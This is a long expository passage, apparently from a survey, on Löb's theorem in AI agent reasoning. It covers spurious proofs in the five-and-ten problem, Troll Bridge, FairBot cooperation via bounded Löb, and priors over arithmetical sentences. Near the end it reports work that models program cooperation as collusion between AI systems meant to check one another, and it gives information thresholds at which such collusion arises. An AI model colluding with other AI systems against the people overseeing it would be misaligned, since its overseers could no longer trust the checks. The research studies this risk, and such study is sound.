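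The usual arguments about proofs stop working without products. Joining two proofs or substituting a numeral into a formula requires numbers far larger than the original codes, and a theory that cannot prove that such numbers exist cannot prove all three derivability conditions. An agent with such a theory can state that its proofs never end in a contradiction, but it lacks much of the arithmetic it would use to reason about programs. The earlier argument from consistency to trust in Π1 sentences does not carry over automatically, because it used facts about provability that PA can prove.

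Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives up a derivability condition instead. He reads □ as "the agent believes" or "the agent knows", following the logician Raymond Smullyan, who noticed that reasoners who believe propositions behave much like theories that prove them. D2 then means that the agent's beliefs are closed under modus ponens. D3 means that if the agent believes φ, it also believes that it believes φ, which philosophers call positive introspection. The most common logic of belief has both conditions, along with an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. If the agent can also form sentences like L, Löb's theorem follows, and the agent believes a contradiction. The most common logic of knowledge contains the principle that whatever is known is true. Since the agent knows this principle, Löb's theorem implies that it knows every sentence.

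Ahrenbach's two logics drop positive introspection, so an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. In the first logic, an agent believes φ only if its beliefs are consistent with its knowing φ. The second logic weakens this requirement slightly. He shows that Löb's theorem does not follow from the axioms of either logic. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA cannot avoid Löb's theorem by dropping positive introspection, because D3 is provable for the standard provability formula.

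Knowledge can still lead to a contradiction if we give up positive introspection. Write Kφ for "the agent knows φ", and suppose the agent can form a sentence U equivalent to ¬KU. Both logics contain KU → U, because knowledge implies truth. Since U implies ¬KU, KU also implies ¬KU, so ¬KU holds. This proves U, which is equivalent to ¬KU. Both logics also have the rule that the agent knows whatever is provable, so KU follows, contradicting ¬KU. Richard Montague published a general result of this kind in 1963. Ahrenbach insists that human-like agents can form self-referential sentences, so his knowledge operator fails by his own standard. The argument does not apply to his belief operator, because belief does not imply truth.

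Ahrenbach also considers keeping Löb's theorem and abandoning the principle that knowledge implies truth. Smullyan called such reasoners "modest" because they are confident that a belief is correct only when they have a reason for that particular belief. Ahrenbach sets this option aside because it breaks with what philosophers have always meant by knowledge. However, he notes that a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length helps programs cooperate when they can read one another's source code.

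### Agents that act on probabilities

All these responses assume that an agent needs a proof before it acts. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, citing Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, objects that agents that maximise expected utility do not need one. They weigh an action's possible results by probability, so they can build a successor if it will probably do well. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong likewise observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

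Löb's theorem limits what T can prove, but an agent may still give a high probability to sentences that T does not prove. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.999 to the claim that T is sound. Then the probability that T proves φ and φ is false is at most 0.001. If the agent gave probability 0.5 to the claim that T proves φ, then on learning that T does prove φ, it should raise its probability for φ to at least 0.998, even without a proof of □φ → φ.

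The guarantee is weaker for theorems the agent did not expect to be provable. If the agent had given □φ a probability of only 0.01, the same calculation guarantees at least 0.9, and for a probability of 0.001 it guarantees nothing. Small risks also add up over generations. If each successor has an independent one in a thousand chance of abandoning its predecessor's goals, the chance that the goals survive a thousand generations is about 37 per cent. Keeping the total risk to one per cent over a billion generations would require a risk of no more than about one in a hundred billion per generation. An ordinary track record cannot establish a risk that low, which is one reason why proofs attracted people who think about self-modification.

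Expected utility reasoning has a separate difficulty with smarter successors. Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty, so an agent that knew its successor's program and inputs could calculate exactly what the successor would do. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual framework therefore does not respect the Vingean principle. A realistic agent cannot do this calculation, so it has to judge the successor by general features, such as the quality of its probabilities.

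The objection also does not explain where the 0.999 comes from. An agent that relies on a successor's probabilities, or on its own future ones, must expect events given probability 0.9 to happen about nine times in ten. A probabilistic agent that simply starts with this expectation has not derived it from anything, just as a proof-based agent cannot derive its trust from T. The expectation might be wrong, and the agent would check it using the same possibly faulty probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved that their logical inductors come to trust their own future probabilities, approximately and in the long run.

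Escaping Löb's theorem also does not show that agents will preserve their goals and methods. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong offered no positive result of that kind. They sketch some such results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

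## Choosing actions by searching for proofs

An agent can use proofs to choose between actions as well as to approve them. One such agent knows its own source code, searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I do a, I get u", and takes the action with the best proved result. This agent does much worse than one would expect in some situations and much better in others. Both effects come from Löb's theorem, by which a theory T that proves □P → P also proves P.

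### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note and cares only about money. Write A for the agent's choice and U for the amount it receives. The universe is a short program that outputs 10 if A = 10 and 5 if A = 5. The agent is a program too:

1. Search for proofs of sentences of the form (A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y), where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
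2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take 5.
3. If the search ends without one, take 10.

The two programs can refer to each other's source code by the method that lets a program calculate its own number.

The agent seems certain to take 10, because 10 really is worth more. But let φ be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

Suppose the agent finds a proof of φ. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five dollars and receives 5, so the first half of φ is true. The second half is also true, because A = 10 is false and an implication with a false "if" part is true. So φ is true if the agent finds a proof of it. This argument uses only the source code of the two programs, so it can be formalized in T, and T proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ. The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

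Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is correct, and both halves of φ are true. But the agent wrongly treats "A = 10 → U = 0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took 10, when the sentence is true only because the agent does not take 10. T also proves A = 10 → U = 10 from the universe's program, and the two implications together show that A is not 10. Giving the agent more time does not help, because a longer search is more likely to reach the spurious proof.

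The argument assumes that the agent will find a proof of φ if there is one. That is true of an agent that searches forever, but an agent with a limited search could miss a long proof. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, described below, shows that if the limit is large enough, a proof of φ fits within it. With a very small limit, the agent finds nothing and takes 10.

Search order can also matter. The agent above ignores proofs that favour 10, because 10 is its default. Another agent might stop at the first proof it finds of any sentence of this form and take the action that the sentence favours. If it tries short proofs first, it takes 10, because it is easy to prove that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10. However, Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they hardly get longer when the universe becomes harder to predict.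 Suppose the universe uses a long calculation to determine the payment for 10, and the result is 10. A genuine proof has to deal with this calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent does not take 10.

Using probabilities does not by itself remove the difficulty. To find the expected value of taking 10, an agent would usually divide the probability of "I take 10 and receive u" by the probability of "I take 10". If it is certain that it will take 5, both probabilities are 0 and the division is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer may still be absurd. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path. It believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. It therefore expects a terrible outcome from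 going right and keeps going left, whatever lies on the right.

### Defying proofs about oneself

Suppose an agent always takes an action if it finds a proof that it will take that action. Then T proves that if "the agent takes action a" is provable, the agent takes a, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the agent takes a. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, concludes that such an agent will commit to the first action for which it encounters such a proof, even if the action is bad and an adversary supplied the proof.

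As a remedy, Casper describes an agent that first searches for a proof, up to some length k, that it will take a particular action, and takes a different action if it finds one. If T is consistent, it contains no such proof, because the agent would find the proof and act differently, and T could prove this by tracing the agent's run. The program version of Rosser's argument uses the same reasoning. The agent therefore never has to apply this rule, but having the rule changes what T can prove.

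In the five-and-ten problem, the agent then searches for proofs about payments up to some smaller length m. Suppose it found a proof of A = 10 → U = 0. Combining this with the correct proof of A = 10 → U = 10 would give a proof that A is not 10, and therefore that A is 5. If k is large enough to cover both proofs and the few steps that join them, the agent would already have found this proof in its first search and taken 10, and T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the second search finds no spurious proof about taking 10. The same argument excludes spurious proofs about taking 5. The agent finds proofs of A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 10, provided they have length at most m, and takes 10. This protection requires a larger k if the universe's payments are harder to work out.

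Demski and Garrabrant give a similar rule for agents that use probabilities, in which an agent that is too sure about its action takes a different one. The agent therefore tries every action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it can learn from experience what each one leads to. But an action taken as an unpredictable exception may have different results from the same action taken as a habit. In their example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. An applicant who steals only as a rare experiment may still get the job and may learn that stealing is profitable, even though the interviewer would not hire someone who would steal regularly.

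### Troll Bridge

Agents that defy proofs about themselves face a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent has to cross a river. Swimming is worth 0 and crossing the bridge safely is worth 1. A troll under the bridge knows everything about the agent and blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without believing that crossing has positive expected value. The explosion has a negative value, b.

Let β be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". Casper sketches an argument that T proves β. For an agent that defies proofs about itself, it goes as follows:

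1. Suppose the agent has proved β. It then expects crossing to be worth less than swimming, so it will swim unless it is defying a proof that it will swim.
2. If it crosses in defiance of such a proof, T proves both that it swims and that it crosses, so T is inconsistent.
3. An agent that crosses for this reason does not believe that crossing is worthwhile, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if β is provable, β is true.

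By Löb's theorem, T proves β, so the agent swims. But the troll would have left the bridge alone if the agent had crossed believing it was safe.

Casper finds this behaviour odd for two reasons. First, the agent thinks that its own crossing would show that its logic is inconsistent, which is a strange conclusion to draw from crossing a bridge. Second, the agent refuses to cross regardless of the odds, even if the penalty for an explosion is only 0.0001 and it initially gave an explosion a probability of 0.0001.

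As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent uses implications it can prove to work out what would happen if it took an action. Casper calls this an inferential theory of counterfactuals and discusses replacing it with a subjective one, in which the agent's expectations about crossing need not follow from such implications. An agent that had proved β might then still expect crossing to go well, and cross. Step 1 therefore fails, so T no longer proves β by this route, and the agent is free to cross. This leaves open where the agent's expectations should come from, and why an agent that may disregard "if I cross, the bridge blows up" should not also disregard "if I take 10, I get 10".

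### How two FairBots cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

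In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates exactly when its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. But adding a comment to one of the copies makes both defect.

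FairBot's choice depends on what its opponent does, not on how the opponent's code is written. It searches for a proof in T that the opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If T is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

It is less clear what two FairBots do when they meet. Each seems to wait for the other to cooperate first, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none answered correctly at first. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, credits the solution to Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues, who published *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* in 2014.

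Let a be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and b the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". From the two programs, T proves a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. It then proves each of these lines:

1. □(a ∧ b) → □a ∧ □b, because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each
2. □a ∧ □b → a ∧ b, from the two equivalences
3. □(a ∧ b) → a ∧ b, from lines 1 and 2
4. a ∧ b, by Löb's theorem from line 3

Since a and b are both provable, each FairBot finds the proof it searches for, and they cooperate. The programs can be in different languages, as long as T can prove the two equivalences. When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, "FairBot cooperates" is equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence. Löb answered Henkin's question by showing that such sentences are provable, so the copies cooperate.

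The expected regress would occur if each program predicted the other by running it, but the proof from Löb's theorem doesn't require running either program. Other researchers have studied programs that simulate their opponents. Levine explains that these avoid an endless regress because each program has a small probability of acting without simulating.

FairBot benefits from the same kind of self-fulfilling proof that misleads the agent in the five-and-ten problem. The spurious sentence about taking 10 is true because the agent never takes 10, whereas "Both FairBots cooperate" is true because both programs do cooperate.

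Critch also uses FairBot to question causal decision theory, which recommends choosing an action by what it causes. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment. Even though neither printout causes the other, neither FairBot could collect 3 by printing "defect". A program that would print "defect" is a different program, and the other FairBot would not find a proof that it cooperates, so no opponent can get 3 from FairBot.

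### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

A FairBot with no limit on its search never reaches a decision if its opponent defects. Critch therefore studies FairBotₖ, which searches only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. He counts symbols instead of lines because a single line could be too long to fit in any computer.

□[n]φ means that φ has a proof of at most n symbols. FairBotₖ's program guarantees that if "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ" has a proof of at most k symbols, then that sentence is true. This is weaker than the assumption of Löb's theorem, which covers proofs of every length. For any particular n, T proves □[n]φ → φ for every sentence φ, even 0=S0. This is because a finite check settles whether φ has a proof of at most n symbols. If φ has such a proof, T proves φ, and otherwise T proves ¬□[n]φ. T can derive the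 implication in either case, so a version of Löb's theorem that assumed it only for a single n would let T prove every sentence.

Critch's parametric bounded theorem asks for one proof that covers all values of k at once. Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If T proves

∀k (□[f(k)] p(k) → p(k)),

then there is a threshold above which T proves p(k) for every k, again with a single proof. For FairBotₖ against itself, p(k) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ" and f(k) is k. The assumption follows from the program, so above some threshold the two copies cooperate.

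The theorem depends on the cost of each step in a proof. Critch assumes that the proof system can represent every computable function, can write the number k with a number of symbols proportional to lg k (the logarithm of k to base 2), and allows abbreviations for long expressions. The second derivability condition, D2, then becomes

□[m](φ → ψ) → (□[n]φ → □[m + n + c]ψ)

for some constant c, which is the cost of joining the two proofs. D3 becomes

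□[n]φ → □[E(n)] □[n]φ,

where E(n) is the number of symbols T needs to verify a proof of n symbols. The function f has to grow faster than E applied to any fixed multiple of lg k. Critch thinks it reasonable to expect E(n) to be proportional to n in practical theorem provers, but he does not prove it for a particular system.

To prove the theorem, choose a function g that grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a free variable provides a formula ψ(k) such that T proves, for all sufficiently large k:

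1. ψ(k) ↔ (□[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k)), by the diagonal lemma
2. □[g(k)] ψ(k) → □[f(k)] p(k), by the bounded forms of D2 and D3, because the combined cost is less than f(k)
3. □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k), by assumption
4. □[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k), from lines 2 and 3
5. ψ(k), from lines 1 and 4
6. □[g(k)] ψ(k), by substituting the numeral for k into the proof of line 5
7. p(k), from lines 4 and 6

The length of numerals matters most at line 6. Line 5 is a statement about all large k, and its proof has a fixed length. To get from there to a proof of ψ(k) for a particular k, we have to write down k. Binary numerals add a number of symbols proportional to lg k, so for large k the whole proof fits within g(k). Unary numerals add more than k symbols, which exceeds FairBotₖ's budget.

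The sentence "my opponent cooperates with FairBotₖ" also contains k. If k were written in unary, the sentence alone would exceed the budget, so FairBotₖ would defect against everyone, including a program that always cooperates.

Critch extends the result to programs with different designs and budgets. He calls an agent with budget k "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code. For a suitable function G, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both budgets exceed some threshold. If E(n) is proportional to n, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² grows fast enough.

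### A concrete proof system

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaces these general assumptions with one specific proof system, S, and checks its results with the proof assistant Lean. S is Peano arithmetic with two new constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which.

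They go through the list of four assumptions about the proof system in a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell:

| Assumption | What happens to it in S |
|---|---|
| The system can express every computable function | It holds because S contains Peano arithmetic |
| The system can write k with about lg k symbols | It holds because S uses binary numerals |
| Proofs can use abbreviations | The argument no longer needs it |
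| Verifying a proof of n symbols takes a number of symbols proportional to n | A theorem with a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in n, replaces it |

The weaker bound is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs whose length is at most a power of lg k, and the sixteenth power of that length is still far below k when k is large. But k may have to be very large, since (lg k)¹⁶ stays below k only from about k = 3 × 10³² onwards, ignoring all constants. This uses an upper bound on how much work verification takes, so the real threshold for cooperation might be much lower. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists without calculating it. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak system, where one could run the bounded searches for two particular agents and record the smallest k at which they cooperate.

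The bound on verification takes up about 96,000 of the formalization's 159,000 lines. AI agents based on large language models wrote most of the Lean code, while the researchers designed the definitions and statements. Lean checks each proof regardless of who wrote it, so a reader who trusts Lean and the logic library mainly has to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

### Swapping cooperation and defection

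The concrete system also made it possible to determine what happens when FairBotₖ plays CupodBot, a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects.

Duclaux and colleagues take any proof in S and exchange the two action constants throughout. The result is also a proof, because the axioms of Peano arithmetic don't mention these constants and S includes the axiom about them in both orders, and it has the same length. FairBotₖ searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot searches for a proof that FairBotₖ defects against it. Exchanging the constants turns one sentence into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBotₖ would have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, yet CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because S is sound. So for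 every k, both searches fail, FairBotₖ defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

This argument requires some care with Gödel numbers, because a sentence about a program has to name the program, and an ordinary numeral for its code would not change when we exchange the constants. FairBotₖ would then remain FairBotₖ instead of becoming CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore take the smaller of the codes of a program and its mirror image and name each program by a term that combines this number with the two action constants. The order of the constants determines which of the two programs the term names, so exchanging them turns the name of one into the name of the other. The result applies to S, whose axioms treat the two actions symmetrically. In a system that called the actions 0 and 1, the exchange could make a valid proof invalid.

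Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in the 2022 paper, which claims that a program called DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. The implication then follows, because its "if" part is false, so DIMCID finds a proof of it and defects. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, DIMCID defects against every opponent once its budget is large enough. Like the agent in the five-and-ten problem, it mistakenly rejects an action because of an implication that is true only because it never takes that action.

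### Proving that a search fails

Some games remain undecided because one program would have to prove that another's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that such a proof can take more work than the search itself. AntiBot searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Like the agents that defy proofs about themselves, AntiBot cannot find such a proof if S is sound. It therefore defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows this.

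One program cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it recognises by searching through proofs of at most k symbols for a proof that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's. Against FairBotₖ this search fails, so the program cooperates. FairBotₖ will cooperate in return only if it can prove this, which takes a proof of at most k symbols that the program's search fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. If it does, FairBotₖ cooperates; otherwise, it defects against a program that cooperates with it.

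The difficulty depends on how briefly S can prove its own consistency up to a limit. For each n, S proves that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, because this takes only a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest such proof has at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough. They prove that if FairBotₖ could find the proof it needs in a game like the one above, about n symbols would be enough.

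The problem also affects attempts to improve on FairBot. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect and receive 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot, from the paper by Bárász and colleagues, exploits such programs because it cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. To recognise a FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot finds no proof of cooperation when it plays the program that always defects. PA cannot prove this without assuming its own consistency, so the original PrudentBot makes this check in a stronger theory. When both programs have a budget of k symbols in S, whether PrudentBot cooperates with FairBotₖ, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the open question about short consistency proofs.

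Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their main table and give the other nine as conditional results. They then use eight of the programs to study a population in which programs meet at random and those with higher payoffs become more common. If the undecided searches are assumed to fail, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations end in full cooperation, with FairBotₖ always among the survivors. If the searches are assumed to succeed, 959 of the 1,000 end in full cooperation.

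Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs with only partial information about their opponents. Each program receives a signal that gives the probability that it is facing each of the eight programs, and cooperates if the ones it would cooperate with have a high enough total probability. When the required probability was 0.8 and the signals reflected how programs behave, a signal that removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity left mutual defection as the only equilibrium outcome. At 48 per cent, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in this threshold because they use cooperation to model collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. The exact figure depends on the payoffs and the choice of eight programs, and these programs can consult proofs about each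 other that no one could find in practice.

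## What probabilities over arithmetical sentences can and cannot satisfy

FairBot defects whenever it fails to find a proof that its opponent cooperates, even if cooperation is very likely. An agent that acts on what is likely needs probabilities for arithmetical sentences, including sentences about programs it has not run. The standard rules of probability require these probabilities to reflect more about arithmetic than any program can compute.

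### Logical omniscience and coherence

If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this rule to the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If the sentence is true, a calculation proves it, and a provable sentence follows from any sentence, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who obeys the rule must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. The same is true of every theorem, however long its shortest proof. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

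Ian Hacking and Paul Christiano proposed enforcing the rule only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this does not determine which probabilities the reasoner should use before it finds that proof.

In 1964 Haim Gaifman stated the standard rules for sentences of a formal language. Applied to Peano arithmetic (PA), they say that an assignment P of numbers from 0 to 1 to sentences is coherent if

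- P(φ) = 1 whenever PA proves φ, and
- P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true (∨ means "or").

The other familiar rules follow. PA proves φ ∨ ¬φ, so P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), and every refutable sentence has probability 0. If PA proves φ → ψ, then it refutes φ ∧ ¬ψ, so P(φ) + P(¬ψ) ≤ 1 and therefore P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

Coherent assignments can differ only on sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, such as Con(PA). Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that every coherent assignment comes from spreading probability over the complete consistent theories that extend PA, where P(φ) is the total probability of the theories that contain φ. Some of these theories contain Con(PA) and others contain its negation, but all of them give the same value for each digit of π.

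### No program computes a coherent assignment

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a logic of induction whose language was rich enough for science and whose probabilities a "learning machine" could use. Mercier and colleagues take arithmetic as the minimum such a language must contain, and ask whether a program could compute the probabilities P. Such a program must take any sentence φ and any allowed error, and output a fraction within that error of P(φ).

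Suppose PA is consistent and a program computes a coherent P. For each sentence φ, compute P(φ) to within 1/4, and put φ in a set S if the result is greater than 1/2. If PA proves φ, the result is at least 3/4, so φ is in S. If PA refutes φ, the result is at most 1/4, so φ is not in S. So S is a decidable set that contains every provable sentence and no refutable one. S does not decide provability, because it may also contain sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, but the argument that showed provability to be undecidable also rules out such a set. Take a sentence E that PA proves equivalent to "E is not in S". If E is in S, PA refutes E, but S contains no refutable sentences. If E is not in S, PA proves E, but S contains every provable sentence. The provable and refutable sentences are therefore computably inseparable, meaning that no decidable set contains all of the former and none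 of the latter, and so no program computes a coherent P for PA.

Given any program that supposedly computes P, we can also build a program r that runs it to estimate the probability of "r outputs 1" to within 1/4. If the estimate is greater than 1/2, r outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1. PA can prove what r outputs by tracing its run, so a coherent P would give "r outputs 1" probability 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. In both cases the estimate is off by at least 1/2. Correcting this one estimate does not help, because we can build a new r from the corrected program.

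A program that produces only lower bounds, rising towards P(φ), would be no easier to find than one that computes P(φ), because we could run it on both φ and ¬φ. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), a lower bound for P(¬φ) gives an upper bound for P(φ), and we can run the program until the two bounds are as close as we want. The same argument works for upper bounds. Mercier and colleagues rule out both kinds of program in another way. They use the assignment to build a complete theory, going through all sentences and keeping each one or its negation so that the conjunction of the sentences kept so far always has positive probability. This theory is a complete consistent extension of PA, and by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem no program can list one.

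### Values that a program approaches in the limit

No program computes a coherent P, but there are programs that revise their outputs over time so that Pₜ(φ), the output at stage t, converges to P(φ) for every φ.

Mercier and colleagues start with a construction that Solomon Feferman carried out inside PA in 1960. It goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless PA, together with the sentences already accepted, refutes it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and all others get 0. No program can tell in general whether a refutation exists, but a program can search the proofs of length up to t at stage t and revise its decisions when it finds one. The decision about the first sentence changes at most once. After it has settled, the decision about the second changes at most once more, and so on, so every decision eventually settles.

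This assignment is coherent, but a reasoner that uses it cannot learn by conditioning, because every sentence already has probability 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore mix several such assignments with fixed weights. For example, we could build one complete theory starting from PA + Con(PA) and another from PA + ¬Con(PA), with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Con(PA) then has probability 0.7. A reasoner that comes to accept Con(PA) discards the second theory, and sentences that belonged only to that theory drop to probability 0.

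No program can compute, for every φ and every distance ε > 0, a stage after which Pₜ(φ) stays within ε of P(φ), because we could then use it to compute P. At any stage, Pₜ(φ) may be far too high or far too low. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that, until it runs a program, is certain both that the program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1. Such a reasoner can still be coherent in the limit.

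Mercier and colleagues think a probability is useless to finite beings if we can reach it only in the limit. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually know something about how fast the error shrinks. Mercier and colleagues suggest, as one alternative, requiring less than coherence. A reasoner that has learned A and A → B would have to conclude B, but it would not have to know every theorem from the start.

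### Demski's random theories

Feferman's construction depends on the order in which we happen to list the sentences. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), chooses them at random instead:

1. Draw a sentence at random, in a way that gives every sentence some chance.
2. Keep it if it is consistent with the sentences kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

P(φ) is the probability that φ is eventually kept. Demski draws sentences with a random grammar, which chooses each part of a sentence with a fixed probability. To number a variable, for example, it picks each of the ten digits with probability 1/11 and stops with probability 1/11. Long sentences are therefore much less likely to come up early. Demski starts with no axioms, but starting with the axioms of PA on the list gives an assignment for PA.

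The assignment is coherent. Every theorem is certain to be drawn eventually, and it is kept because it never contradicts the sentences already kept. For any other sentence φ, the list will contain either φ or ¬φ, because once the kept sentences rule out one of them, they imply the other, which can then never be discarded. If φ and ψ exclude each other, the list contains φ ∨ ψ exactly when it contains one of them, so their probabilities add up.

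A toy version with two unrelated sentences A and B shows how the probabilities arise. Suppose we can draw only A, ¬A, B, ¬B and A → B, each with a chance of 1/5. The probability that the list will contain B depends on which sentence comes first:

| First sentence | Probability of B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | B and A → B both lead to B, and ¬B excludes it |
| ¬A | 1/2 | Only B and ¬B still matter |
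| B | 1 | B is on the list |
| ¬B | 0 | B contradicts the list |
| A → B | 5/8 | A, ¬A, B and ¬B lead to B with probability 1, 1/2, 1 and 0 |

The average is 67/120, or about 0.56. The same method gives 53/120 for A and 37/120 for A ∧ B, so the probability of B given A is 37/53, or about 0.70. Learning A makes B more likely because the list may contain A → B.

No program can carry out step 2 exactly. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes that the true form of Demski's prior calls a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts. Demski therefore approximates P(φ) by building many lists. For the first list, the program spends one unit of time looking for a contradiction after each draw, for the second list two units, and so on. It stops each list when φ or ¬φ is kept, and counts how often φ wins. Some early lists contain contradictions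 that the program had no time to find. But every contradiction has a finite proof, so such lists become rarer and the proportion of wins for φ approaches P(φ). (Demski's printed code also stops when it draws φ and then discards it, so a working version has to check that φ is still on the list.)

The approximation is not logically omniscient. If φ has a proof that is too long to find in the time available, the program treats φ like any other unproved sentence and assigns it a probability based on the connections found so far. It may therefore give a theorem a probability well below 1 for a long time.

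The post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* builds on this idea with a version that draws programs instead of single sentences. *An Untrollable Mathematician* also builds on it, using the fact that any undecided sentence might be drawn next. This keeps the sentence's probability above a fixed minimum and below a fixed maximum, so nobody can push it arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 by choosing the order in which to present proofs.

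### Certainty from instances

Checking more and more even numbers without finding a counterexample makes Goldbach's conjecture seem more plausible. Gaifman's condition requires the probability of a general statement to equal the limit of the probabilities of its instances taken together:

P(∀x ψ(x)) = the limit of P(ψ(0) ∧ ψ(1) ∧ … ∧ ψ(n)) as n grows.

Demski's prior does not satisfy this condition, as he acknowledges. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA does not prove it. PA proves every instance, so each instance has probability 1, and so does every finite conjunction of instances. But "there is a counterexample" is consistent with PA and has a fixed positive chance of being the first sentence drawn. The conjecture therefore has probability below 1, however many instances are verified.

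In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) adopt Gaifman's condition because they want observations to confirm general hypotheses. Suppose "all ravens are black" starts with probability 0.1. Under Gaifman's condition, the probability that the first n ravens are all black falls towards 0.1 as n grows. After we observe that the first n ravens are black, the probability of the hypothesis is 0.1 divided by that probability, which rises towards 1 as n grows.

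This works only if the hypothesis starts with positive probability. Hutter and colleagues therefore add the Cournot condition, that possible sentences have positive probability. They cannot require this of every consistent sentence, because ¬Con(PA) is consistent with PA but must have probability 0 under Gaifman's condition. ¬Con(PA) is true only if some number codes a proof of a contradiction, and PA refutes this for each particular number. Their version of the Cournot condition covers only sentences that are true in some interpretation where any two different functions differ at an argument the language can name. For arithmetic, this excludes interpretations with nonstandard numbers.

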